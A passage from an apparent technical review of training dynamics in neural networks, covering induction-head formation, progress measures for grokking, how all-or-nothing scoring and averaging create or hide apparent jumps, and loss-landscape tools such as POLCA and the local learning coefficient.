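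Unlike in the symmetric product model, where the three numbers rise together and each is held back by the other two, the numbers here rise one after another. No part is entirely useless alone, because even untrained attention lets some signal through. For large N, γ is ready long before the circuit works. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that label copying improved earlier than the rest of the circuit, although the two networks are too different for this to be strong confirmation.

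### Steady data, changing effect

A sudden change could also have a simpler cause, such as a sudden supply of suitable training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides the best evidence against this for models trained on ordinary text. Its method estimates, considering only a head's own weights, how the head's induction behaviour would change if one training sample counted slightly more. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of repeated nonsense. The top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence.

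The team then retrained the models to check these estimates. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had no such effect. Runs with more or fewer influential samples eventually reached similar scores, so these samples affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed.

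The influential samples mentioned earlier were spread evenly across 100-step intervals, with no cluster around the transition. Estimating influence for all of Pythia's training data would have taken too much compute, so the team focused on a window that includes the heads' emergence.

Masking 95% of the samples in this window left about 51 of the 1,024 sequences in each of Pythia's usual batches. The team still reports a "non-trivial increase" in the induction score. So the head continues to develop on a small fraction of the data, but the result doesn't show that it forms as quickly or as fully as usual.

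*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* seems to suggest the opposite. In its separate estimates for each checkpoint of a small retrained model, the influence of induction patterns rose sharply as the circuit formed. Giving these patterns extra weight just as the circuit began to form made the heads develop considerably faster than doing so earlier. On public Pythia checkpoints, the influence of such patterns on one another began to strengthen around step 128 and kept growing until about step 30,000, so the change isn't confined to a short window.

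The two results are compatible. If a corpus is well shuffled, repetitive text arrives at a steady rate throughout training, but how much the model can learn from it changes. In the product model, the data never change because the target is always 1, yet the push on a becomes about 22 times stronger as b and c grow from 0.1 to 0.5. Similarly, a repetitive document could have little effect on a matching head until layer 1 provides something to match, and a large effect afterwards.

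*Mechanistic Data Attribution* attributes the head's sudden formation to steady accumulation up to a threshold, but its experiments don't distinguish this from feedback between parts. Either process would make a head form suddenly from an even supply of data, and neither the even spread of the data nor the masking test shows how the parts of the circuit grow.

### Are the parts really gradual?

In the invented network A, accuracy jumped although nothing inside the network sped up. The combined-parts view works as a compromise in this case, with both readings right, because the parts changed gradually and the whole changed abruptly. This is a form of gradual reweighting that looks abrupt from outside.

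This view works much less well for the induction circuit. The smooth curves in Singh and colleagues' experiments come from networks that were given the other parts already formed. In the ordinary training run, their measurements of the parts jumped too. In Muşat and colleagues' network, α emerges quickly because β and γ are already there. The parts' growth rates depend on one another, so "gradual" describes how each part would grow under more favorable conditions. For this circuit, the view mainly explains why abrupt formation happens, and it belongs with the saddle theory, which explains plateaus in much the same way.

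This view still adds to the abrupt-formation reading the idea that part of a circuit can be in place before the loss falls much. At time 5 in the product model, a has doubled from its starting value while the loss has fallen by only 1.4%. The lead is longer in Muşat and colleagues' network, where γ emerges after a time proportional to N and the full circuit after a time proportional to N². At least in these networks, a researcher who knew what to measure could anticipate the change.

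This view is much less useful for determining whether a new circuit replaces an old one. The parts of the product model don't compete, so its curve would be the same whether or not the older mechanism survived. Singh and colleagues needed an ablation to find out what happened in their network. Before the phase change, layer-1 heads lowered the loss by contributing directly to the output. By the end, ablating that direct path reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the older contribution had stopped mattering.

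## What progress measures can and cannot show

If part of a circuit can be in place before the loss falls, researchers need another quantity to track until then, called a progress measure. The idea comes from 2022 work on sparse parity, a task in which a network might see 50 bits and have to tell whether an odd number of three particular bits are ones. The network has to learn which three bits matter, out of 19,600 possible sets. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops.

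During the plateau in this curve, the weights on the relevant bits kept growing, and the loss fell only once they exceeded the weights on all the other bits. The curve alone could also fit a blind search for the right bits, but such a search would leave the network no closer to success late in the plateau than at the start.

A loose definition of a progress measure was enough to rule out blind search. It included any function of the state of training that helped to predict how much longer the network would take. Even the step number would count for a program that tries every set in a fixed order. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition, which requires the measure to change earlier and more smoothly than the behaviour and to have a causal link to the behaviour.

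### A network that memorises first

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early but generalises to new ones only after much more training. Nanda and colleagues studied this in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and each step used all of these training pairs. Weight decay also shrank every weight slightly at each step. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. On the other pairs it stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

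The finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is right.
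4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer off by eight scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, almost a full turn of 113. This network uses five key frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by eight scores 1.4. When the team removed the key frequencies from the outputs, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, the loss fell by 70%.

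### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these two ablations into progress measures by applying them to earlier checkpoints.

- Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs keep only the waves at the five key frequencies. It shows how well the Fourier circuit does the task alone.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the outputs keep everything except those waves. It shows how well the network does without the circuit. A memorised solution should involve many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it.

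Restricted loss is therefore a test of sufficiency in the stricter sense, and excluded loss is a test of necessity. Together they divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

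During circuit formation, the network came to rely on the Fourier circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. The training loss couldn't show this, because both solutions give the right answers on those pairs. The test loss dropped only during cleanup, after the circuit had formed. The team attributes cleanup to weight decay, which removes what is left of the memorised solution because the Fourier circuit solves the task with smaller weights. They conclude that grokking is a gradual process and not a sudden shift.

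On this account, the new mechanism formed slowly and coexisted with the old one for thousands of steps before replacing it. A new mechanism can therefore form slowly and still replace an old one, although the abrupt-formation reading associates replacement with fast formation.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for predicting when grokking will occur, and the timing can vary widely. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 97. All of them memorised their training pairs within 250 steps, but those that grokked reached 95% test accuracy anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000, depending on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. A more basic obstacle to using restricted loss as a warning is that calculating it requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found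 by analysing the finished network.

### Attention during a plateau

A measure doesn't have to come from a finished network if the task determines which inputs the network should attend to. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on sequences of 16 numbers. It had to output the first number, then the sum of each adjacent pair, modulo 17. Every training step used new random sequences, so the network had no fixed set to memorise, and the plateau appeared in the training loss itself.

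To produce the fifth output, the head needs only the fourth and fifth inputs. The team's attention progress measure is the share of attention that goes to such relevant positions:

attention progress = attention on relevant positions / attention on all positions

Both sums use absolute values because attention can be negative in this simplified transformer. The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling. Early in the plateau, the network had learned to copy the first number but tended to fill the remaining positions with repeated tokens. By about step 50, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the next one. These repetitions became rarer as attention improved, before the loss dropped.

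Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention on relevant positions by 10 from the start of training, and the network learned the task sooner. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the plateau lasted longer. When they fixed the embeddings and attention weights at their final values from an ordinary run and retrained the other layers from scratch, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead fixed the neurons' weights, or the embeddings together with the output layer.

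This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the main bottleneck in this task. The same kind of score could mislead on another task. In the induction experiments, clamping previous-token attention to a perfect pattern barely changed the loss curve, so a researcher tracking that pattern would not have been measuring the bottleneck.

### Two descriptions of grokking

Nanda and colleagues' measures require a known circuit. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, object that finding circuits takes too much human effort, that the resulting measures fit only one task, and that they ignore interactions between components. Their alternative is O-information, which measures how the activities of several neurons depend on each other:

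Ω = (n − 2) × H(all) + sum over j of [H(j) − H(all except j)]

n is the number of variables and H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates, with the variables mostly repeating the same information. For example, three copies of one random bit give Ω = 1. Ω is negative when synergy dominates, with information that appears only in the combination of variables. For example, Ω = −1 for two independent random bits and a third that is 1 only when they differ. Any two of these bits are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

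Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched the combinations of clusters for the strongest synergy and redundancy during training. Redundancy was high at first, then fell rapidly as synergy rose. With strong weight decay, synergy fell soon afterwards as the network generalised. When weight decay was weak, synergy collapsed after its first rise and rose again later. They conclude that grokking is an emergent phase transition caused by neurons interacting as a whole.

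This need not contradict Nanda and colleagues' conclusion, because "emergent" here describes a property of a group of neurons, which could still develop at a "gradual" speed. Restricted loss also measures how well one known solution performs, while synergy measures statistical dependence among neurons, so there is no reason for the two to change at the same rate.

The teams also used different networks, but the same contrast appears within Nanda and colleagues' main run. Restricted loss began to fall well before test loss, while the sparsity of the weights, which measures how concentrated they are on a few frequencies, rose sharply during cleanup. A team that published only the sparsity curve could reasonably have called the transition abrupt. Whether a transition is described as abrupt or gradual can therefore depend on the measure, even for a single set of checkpoints.

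Clauw and colleagues' procedure may make changes look sharper than they are. It picks the strongest of about a thousand possible combinations of ten clusters, and that combination can change from one checkpoint to the next. As a causal test, the team trained only the most synergistic neurons and held the others at zero. With strong weight decay, this smaller network generalised in fewer steps than the full one. But the difference from training only the remaining neurons was not large, and the team calls the finding preliminary.

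### What a measure can miss

Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism. These measures can therefore miss a different mechanism that came earlier, as can Tigges and colleagues' search for a known algorithm.

In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model to fill in missing numbers in 7 × 7 grids, where every row is a mixture of the same two patterns. The loss plateaued until around step 15,000, then dropped. At step 4,000, the model copied the known numbers and put roughly zero in the gaps. When the researchers filled the gaps with another number, the model copied that too. Its attention heads hardly mattered at this stage, since making every head attend equally to all positions left the error on missing numbers at 0.2236. In the finished model, the same change raised that error from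 0.0128 to 0.2183.

A measure based on the finished attention heads would have shown almost nothing at step 4,000, although the model had already learned to copy. It also would not have shown that copying continued after the drop. Ablating attention in the finished model left the error on known numbers below 0.004, so the new mechanism does not seem to have replaced copying.

In the grokking experiment, excluded loss partly deals with this problem because it includes everything outside the final circuit. But it can't separate memorisation from another solution the network might have used earlier. The finished network's embedding contains a sixth frequency that later layers hardly use. Restricted loss leaves this frequency out and excluded loss combines it with everything else, so neither can show whether the frequency once mattered.

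A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. Nanda and colleagues found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons in the finished network, a single frequency largely explains each neuron's activity. If each of these neurons had switched to its frequency in a single step, at a different time during circuit formation, there would have been a switch about every 18 steps, and their combined effect could still have looked smooth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but restricted loss alone can't rule it out. It shows that the circuit's total contribution grew gradually, and a researcher would have to follow the neurons separately to learn whether each one also changed gradually.

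A measure can also rise when no transition follows. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) changed how they divided the sums between training and test data, so that if a + b was in the training set, b + a was too. The network, the settings and the amount of training data stayed the same, but none of ten runs generalised. Some frequencies still stood out in the weights, though much less than in a network that groks, so a researcher tracking them would have seen slight progress towards a transition that never happened. Mehendale and Chopra measured how periodic the neurons' activity was. This measure rose before grokking, but it also rose in every network that never grokked.

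Progress measures can also fail by staying flat for most of a plateau. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. The plateau lasted thousands of steps, but an adapted version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 steps before the test loss did. A flat progress measure is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing inside the network.

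### Causal checks and measures fixed in advance

A progress measure can still be useful despite these problems, but its curve needs support from other experiments. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Progress Measures* that existing measures reveal properties of the trained weights without proving that those properties are necessary. One response is to impose the property early and see whether the network generalises sooner.

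Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a fall in effective rank causes grokking. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which a weight matrix has a substantial effect. Other researchers had seen it fall as networks grok and had proposed that pressure towards simpler weights causes grokking. In this experiment, effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. Limiting the rank of the neurons' input weights from the start never made the average network grok sooner, even though the limits left more directions than the finished solution needs. The same kind of limit on the embedding prevented 15 of 20 runs from grokking. Falling rank therefore seems to be a consequence of grokking.

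To limit a matrix's rank, the team wrote it as a product of two thinner matrices. This changes the speed of training by itself, so they compared each rank-limited network with one that used a full-rank product. A comparison with the ordinary network would have wrongly suggested that low rank speeds up grokking.

The evidence for Nanda and colleagues' explanation also comes partly from interventions. Their transformers did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and weaker weight decay lengthened the delay before they generalised. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which memorising and generalising circuits compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. The theory correctly predicted two further effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised loses the ability when it continues training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises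 late and only partly. These predictions are stronger evidence than a curve fitted to past checkpoints because they could have turned out to be wrong.

The explanation may not hold for every network. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a simpler network without attention, using squared error as the loss. It grokked at about step 12,700 without any weight decay, and a moderate amount of weight decay hardly changed the timing.

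Researchers can also guard against hindsight by choosing the measure before they see the result. Mehendale and Chopra defined their measure of when rank falls on 15 transformer runs, then trained 15 more to test it, and the timing was the same. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses two measures for modular addition that don't require the final key frequencies. One is the share of variation in the neurons' activity that depends only on a + b. For the other, the researchers fit a separate output layer to the training pairs alone and test it on unseen pairs. If that layer gives the right answers, the neurons already contain what the network needs to generalise, even if the network's own output layer doesn't yet use it.

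Measures that apply to many tasks don't require a finished circuit, but they have other drawbacks. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), local complexity needs separate tuning for each architecture and works only with certain kinds of neuron, while weight sparsity and O-information can detect grokking but lack a theory of why generalisation is delayed. Gu and colleagues propose a simple measure for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers. It follows the test loss closely, so it is easy to check but of limited use as an early warning. In networks with more layers, it kept falling while test accuracy fluctuated wildly.

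On the task where restricted loss provided so little advance warning of generalisation, Lin and Wang changed the weight decay for 500 steps, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. In one run, changes during the first 5,000 steps had no consistent effect. From around step 5,000–5,500, stronger weight decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker weight decay delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. At that point, test accuracy was still at chance and would not reach 95% for more than 4,000 steps.

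This shows a change in how training responds, which no measurement of a single checkpoint had shown. But it doesn't identify a circuit, and it can't serve as a warning during training, because the effect of each alteration is known only once the altered network has generalised. It also takes a lot of compute, since that one run required 3,310 altered copies. Lin and Wang chose runs with a long plateau and a sharp transition, and only 105 of 1,000 on this task met their criteria, so it's uncertain whether the pattern would appear in networks where these features are less pronounced.

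## How scores and averages create or hide jumps

Most claims about sudden learning are based on test scores or loss curves rather than progress measures. Test scores and loss curves can both mislead readers about how quickly a model learned. If a score gives no credit for partly right answers, steady improvement can look like a jump. Averaging the loss over thousands of examples can hide many jumps in a smooth curve.

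### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Two lines are enough to prove that all-or-nothing scoring sharpens the curve:

accuracy on whole answers = p × p × … × p = p^L

slope of this accuracy as p rises = L × p^(L−1)

For a long answer, the slope is close to zero when p is small and approaches L as p approaches 1. The same gain in p therefore counts for almost nothing early on and up to L times as much later. With ten tokens:

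| Per-token accuracy | Whole answers right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the second row and the last, per-token accuracy rises by less than a quarter, while whole-answer accuracy rises more than eightfold. If p rose linearly from 0 to 1 over a training run, its transition width would be 80% of the run. Whole-answer accuracy would have a transition width of only 20%, near the end, even though nothing in the model had sped up.

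Real errors are rarely independent. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, whole-answer accuracy would equal the per-token accuracy p, and the sharpening would disappear. Most tasks probably fall between this case and full independence.

Multiple-choice accuracy has an even sharper threshold. The score on a question switches from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most likely one, even if its probability has been rising slowly. Accuracy jumped in the invented network A because all the prompts crossed this threshold at about the same time. If they had crossed it at very different times, average accuracy would have risen gradually.

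A small test set makes the problem worse. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do the task at all.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This argument became well known through a debate about model size. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small language models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance up to a certain model size and then rose sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to the choice of score in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

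"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump as model size increased. The paper then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

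The team also looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. In a hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases appeared under two scores, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they produced a jump on purpose in small image-reconstruction networks. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but when the team counted only images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

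Schaeffer and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that emergent abilities never occur. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

Schaeffer and colleagues searched for jumps using an emergence score, which divides the total improvement by the median improvement between neighbouring model sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this score can miss jumps. For example, if four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the improvements are 5, 10 and 70 points. The total is 85 and the median is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used, even though the last improvement is obviously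 a jump. The survey also names tasks on which it still finds discontinuities, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation.

Thresholds also can't explain a jump in a score that doesn't use one, such as the loss. The loss on a ten-token answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so if they all improve together, the curve for the total has the same shape as the curve for each token. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found as induction heads formed and the steep drop in Chen and colleagues' BERT runs both appeared in the loss.

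*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on checkpoints from models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2. The probability of the right option, a continuous score, began to rise at the same point. Another continuous score, the squared error of the probabilities, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean the model is better at the task. Once the loss fell below about 2.2, performance climbed gradually, so the result shows a late start that thresholds don't explain, but not a sudden rise. The curves plot performance against loss rather than training steps, so they don't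 give a transition width.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) measures the loss on the worst token in the answer, a continuous counterpart to whole-answer accuracy. Small addition models trained with different seeds still fell into separate groups on this measure, so thresholds alone had not created the groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift at the same moment in training. A simultaneous shift is better evidence of an abrupt change than a jump in a single score, although it doesn't identify what changed inside the model.

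A continuous score can hide a real jump. Suppose a model gets each of nine tokens in a ten-token answer right 99% of the time, and the tenth depends on a new mechanism that raises its accuracy from 10% to 99% within a few steps. Whole-answer accuracy jumps from 9% to 90%, but average per-token accuracy rises only from 0.90 to 0.99. In this case, the all-or-nothing score shows the abrupt change more clearly.

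### Many drops, one smooth curve

Averaging over examples can hide jumps much more thoroughly. Suppose a model learns 100 skills over 10,000 steps, one every 100 steps. Each skill takes a single step to learn and lowers the average loss by the same amount. The average loss then has a transition width of 8,000 steps, and with a little noise its curve would look like a straight slope. The smooth front that Martin and colleagues derived for linear networks with many modes arises in the same way.

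An average can also hide a decline. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from the examples in its prompt. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical prompts while getting worse on prompts with unusually large inputs.

One remedy is to plot the loss separately for each example or group of examples. This works if each example depends on one skill. If an example needs several, its loss curve combines their effects, and examples that share only one skill may have quite different curves. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore also splits the loss by the direction in which the weights move.

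### How POLCA works

A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and training moves that point. Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA) estimates how much the movement in each of a few chosen directions changed the loss on each example.

1. *Choose the directions.* The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most strongly. At regular intervals during training, POLCA adds the top eigenvector to its list, after removing any part of the space that earlier directions already cover. It then drops any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, since such directions mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth.
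2. *Assign the loss.* Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the share of an example's loss change that belongs to one direction is approximately

   (slope of the example's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction) + a correction for curvature

Adding up these shares over training gives a projected loss curve for each example in each direction.
3. *Cluster the curves.* For each direction, the team removes the examples whose projected loss rises, then uses a clustering algorithm to group curves of similar shape and set outliers aside. One example can belong to different groups in different directions.

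The team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems. Some digits depend on a carry. In 347 + 285 = 632, for example, the tens column is 4 + 8 plus a 1 carried from the units column, which makes 13, so the tens digit is 3 and a 1 is carried to the hundreds column.

Clustering the ordinary loss curves grouped digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. In the best group, 51.4% of the digits needed one, only slightly above the rates for random inputs, which are about 45% for tens digits and just under 50% for hundreds digits. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% needed a carry, and the group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries that the algorithm had not set aside as outliers. An older method that assigns loss changes to individual weights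 reached 79.2%.

The team also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning those that come after the average loss levels off around step 1,000. They found them in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss.

They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions left after the first step, 22 had at least one cluster that simple grammatical labels could describe. One such cluster consists of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss drops quite suddenly while its ordinary loss falls smoothly. The figure of 22 is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple label would fit a random group of tokens.

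### Could the method create its own breakthroughs?

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by finding the sharpest upward bend in a curve, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT. They measure the bend over intervals of 100 steps. Even an almost straight curve has such a point, and the rule sets no minimum size for the bend. When a score rises, the rule finds the start of the jump, but when a loss falls, the rule as printed finds the end of the drop, where the curve levels off. The figure of 35.5% therefore means that many projected curves have their main bend late in training, but it doesn't measure how sharp those bends are.

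The choice of directions affects the count. With random directions, only 3.1% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs, so splitting up the loss does not automatically produce late bends. But this is a weak control, because 50 random directions in a space with more than nine million dimensions capture almost none of the weights' movement. With Hessian directions computed with the checkpoints in shuffled order, 30.4% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs.

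The random directions also produced a cluster in which 90.2% of the digits needed a carry, though it contained fewer of the carries than POLCA's cluster. A nearly pure cluster therefore doesn't prove that the model learned carrying by moving in that particular direction. The comparison with ordinary loss is also uneven, because POLCA's best cluster could come from any of dozens of directions, while ordinary loss provided only one set of clusters. The team also chose the clustering settings to give the best results on this task.

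Removing rising curves can also make a model appear to have learned when its predictions have not improved. Suppose movement in one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.3 while movement in another raises it by 0.3. The model predicts the token no better than before, but POLCA would keep the falling curve and discard the rising one. This matters in practice because the team removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits in each direction. In the Wikipedia model, they also saw pairs of clusters whose projected losses moved in opposite directions, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar phrases in lists.

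Even so, the carry result is informative because the labels come from arithmetic, not from the clustering. It shows that ordinary loss curves can hide a distinction that matters to how the network learns. It is less certain whether each projected drop is an event in the network or a product of the chosen coordinates. A direct test would be to undo the movement along one direction and check whether the model stops carrying correctly but can still add digits that need no carry.

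### The local learning coefficient

Another way to find hidden changes is to measure the shape of the loss surface around each checkpoint. The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate the surface is, meaning how freely the weights can change without affecting the loss. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. Unlike a circuit-based progress measure, it doesn't require knowing what the network has learned.

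Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Halving ε therefore multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ). With two weights, x and y:

| Loss near the minimum | Area of the low-loss region grows with | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | ε | 1 |
| x² (y has no effect) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
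| x⁴ + y⁴ | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

A lower λ means a more degenerate surface. Making the valley steeper, for instance by changing x² to 100x², doesn't change λ. The two-weight network with loss ½(s − ab)² also has a λ of 1/2 at its solutions, because a can grow while b shrinks to keep their product the same.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Researchers instead let the weights wander at random from a checkpoint, with a pull towards lower loss and a tether to the starting point. They then calculate

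estimate of λ = constant × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

If many changes to the weights leave the loss alone, wandering does little damage and the estimate is low.

The definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, and a network is usually not at one during training. Hoogland and colleagues still found that the estimates were stable throughout training if the tether was strong enough, but they consider the reason an open theoretical question.

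### Five stages in a small language model

They calculated these estimates for the checkpoints of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They then smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where the estimate briefly stops rising or falling. These plateaus divide training into five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
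| 2 | 900–6,500 | It begins to use positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000 to the end | The team found no major change |

The team set the boundaries using the coefficient alone, then identified the changes with separate measurements. At the end of the first stage, for example, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible predictions from the current token alone. Ablating the position information only began to make a noticeable difference in the second stage, and the difference grew during that stage.

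The induction circuit forms over two stages of training, the third and fourth. The two previous-token heads strengthen in both, while the two induction heads develop only in the fourth. These heads already begin to write to and read from the same directions in the residual stream during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs measurably change.

This fits the combined-parts view, but the parts appear in a different order from the one Muşat and colleagues derived for their simplified transformer, where attention to the previous item came last. The difference may come from training on ordinary text, where attention to the previous token also helps a model predict common three-token sequences. Heads that attend this way can therefore be useful before any induction head exists, whereas on the artificial task they were useful only for induction.

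### Reading a stage boundary

A boundary marks a pause in one measurement, and a stage is the period of change between two pauses. Neither has to be abrupt. The fourth stage lasted 8,500 steps, and Hoogland and colleagues expect changes within a stage to be more gradual in larger models. Where the boundaries fall also depends on checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the time axis, and how flat the curve must be to count as a plateau.

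The first four stages appeared with all five seeds, so they are unlikely to be an accident of a single run. The last stage is less stable and split further in three of the five runs, but the team draws no conclusions from this because the estimates are noisy late in training.

A boundary in the coefficient shows that something about the surface changed, but it takes another experiment to establish what changed and identify any circuit involved. A circuit can also form without producing a boundary if it has too little effect on the surface as a whole. According to the paper's title, degeneracy drives development, but the team observed only that the two change together and left the causal question to future work.

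A boundary also doesn't show whether a new mechanism removed an old one. In the third stage, the coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler. The team doesn't know what became simpler, so the fall doesn't show that the model discarded its earlier mechanisms. They suggest that the change may have to do with how heads interact. The usual accounts of learning in steps, including the theory of saddles, predict growing complexity and don't explain the fall.

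### One head at a time

The coefficient summarizes a whole network in a single number, so it can hide changes just as average loss does. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by varying only one head's weights and holding the rest fixed. Its method can also use the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to see which data a head's weights matter for.

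They applied this to the same type of two-layer model. The heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. When the team clustered the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had established separately. Previous-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads each had characteristic curves. Multigram heads help to predict common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more of these combinations also tended to have higher coefficients.

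The two induction heads ended training with nearly the same coefficient on ordinary data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise in patterns common in code. Ablations supported the prediction, since removing the head did the most damage where the repeated patterns involved punctuation and special characters.

The method also revealed a change that the five-stage description leaves out. The team generated text with a one-layer model, which can predict only simple combinations of tokens, and measured each head's coefficient on that text. From around the third stage, the coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads fell relative to their values on ordinary data. The team suspected that these heads were shifting from predicting simple combinations themselves to supplying information to the second layer.

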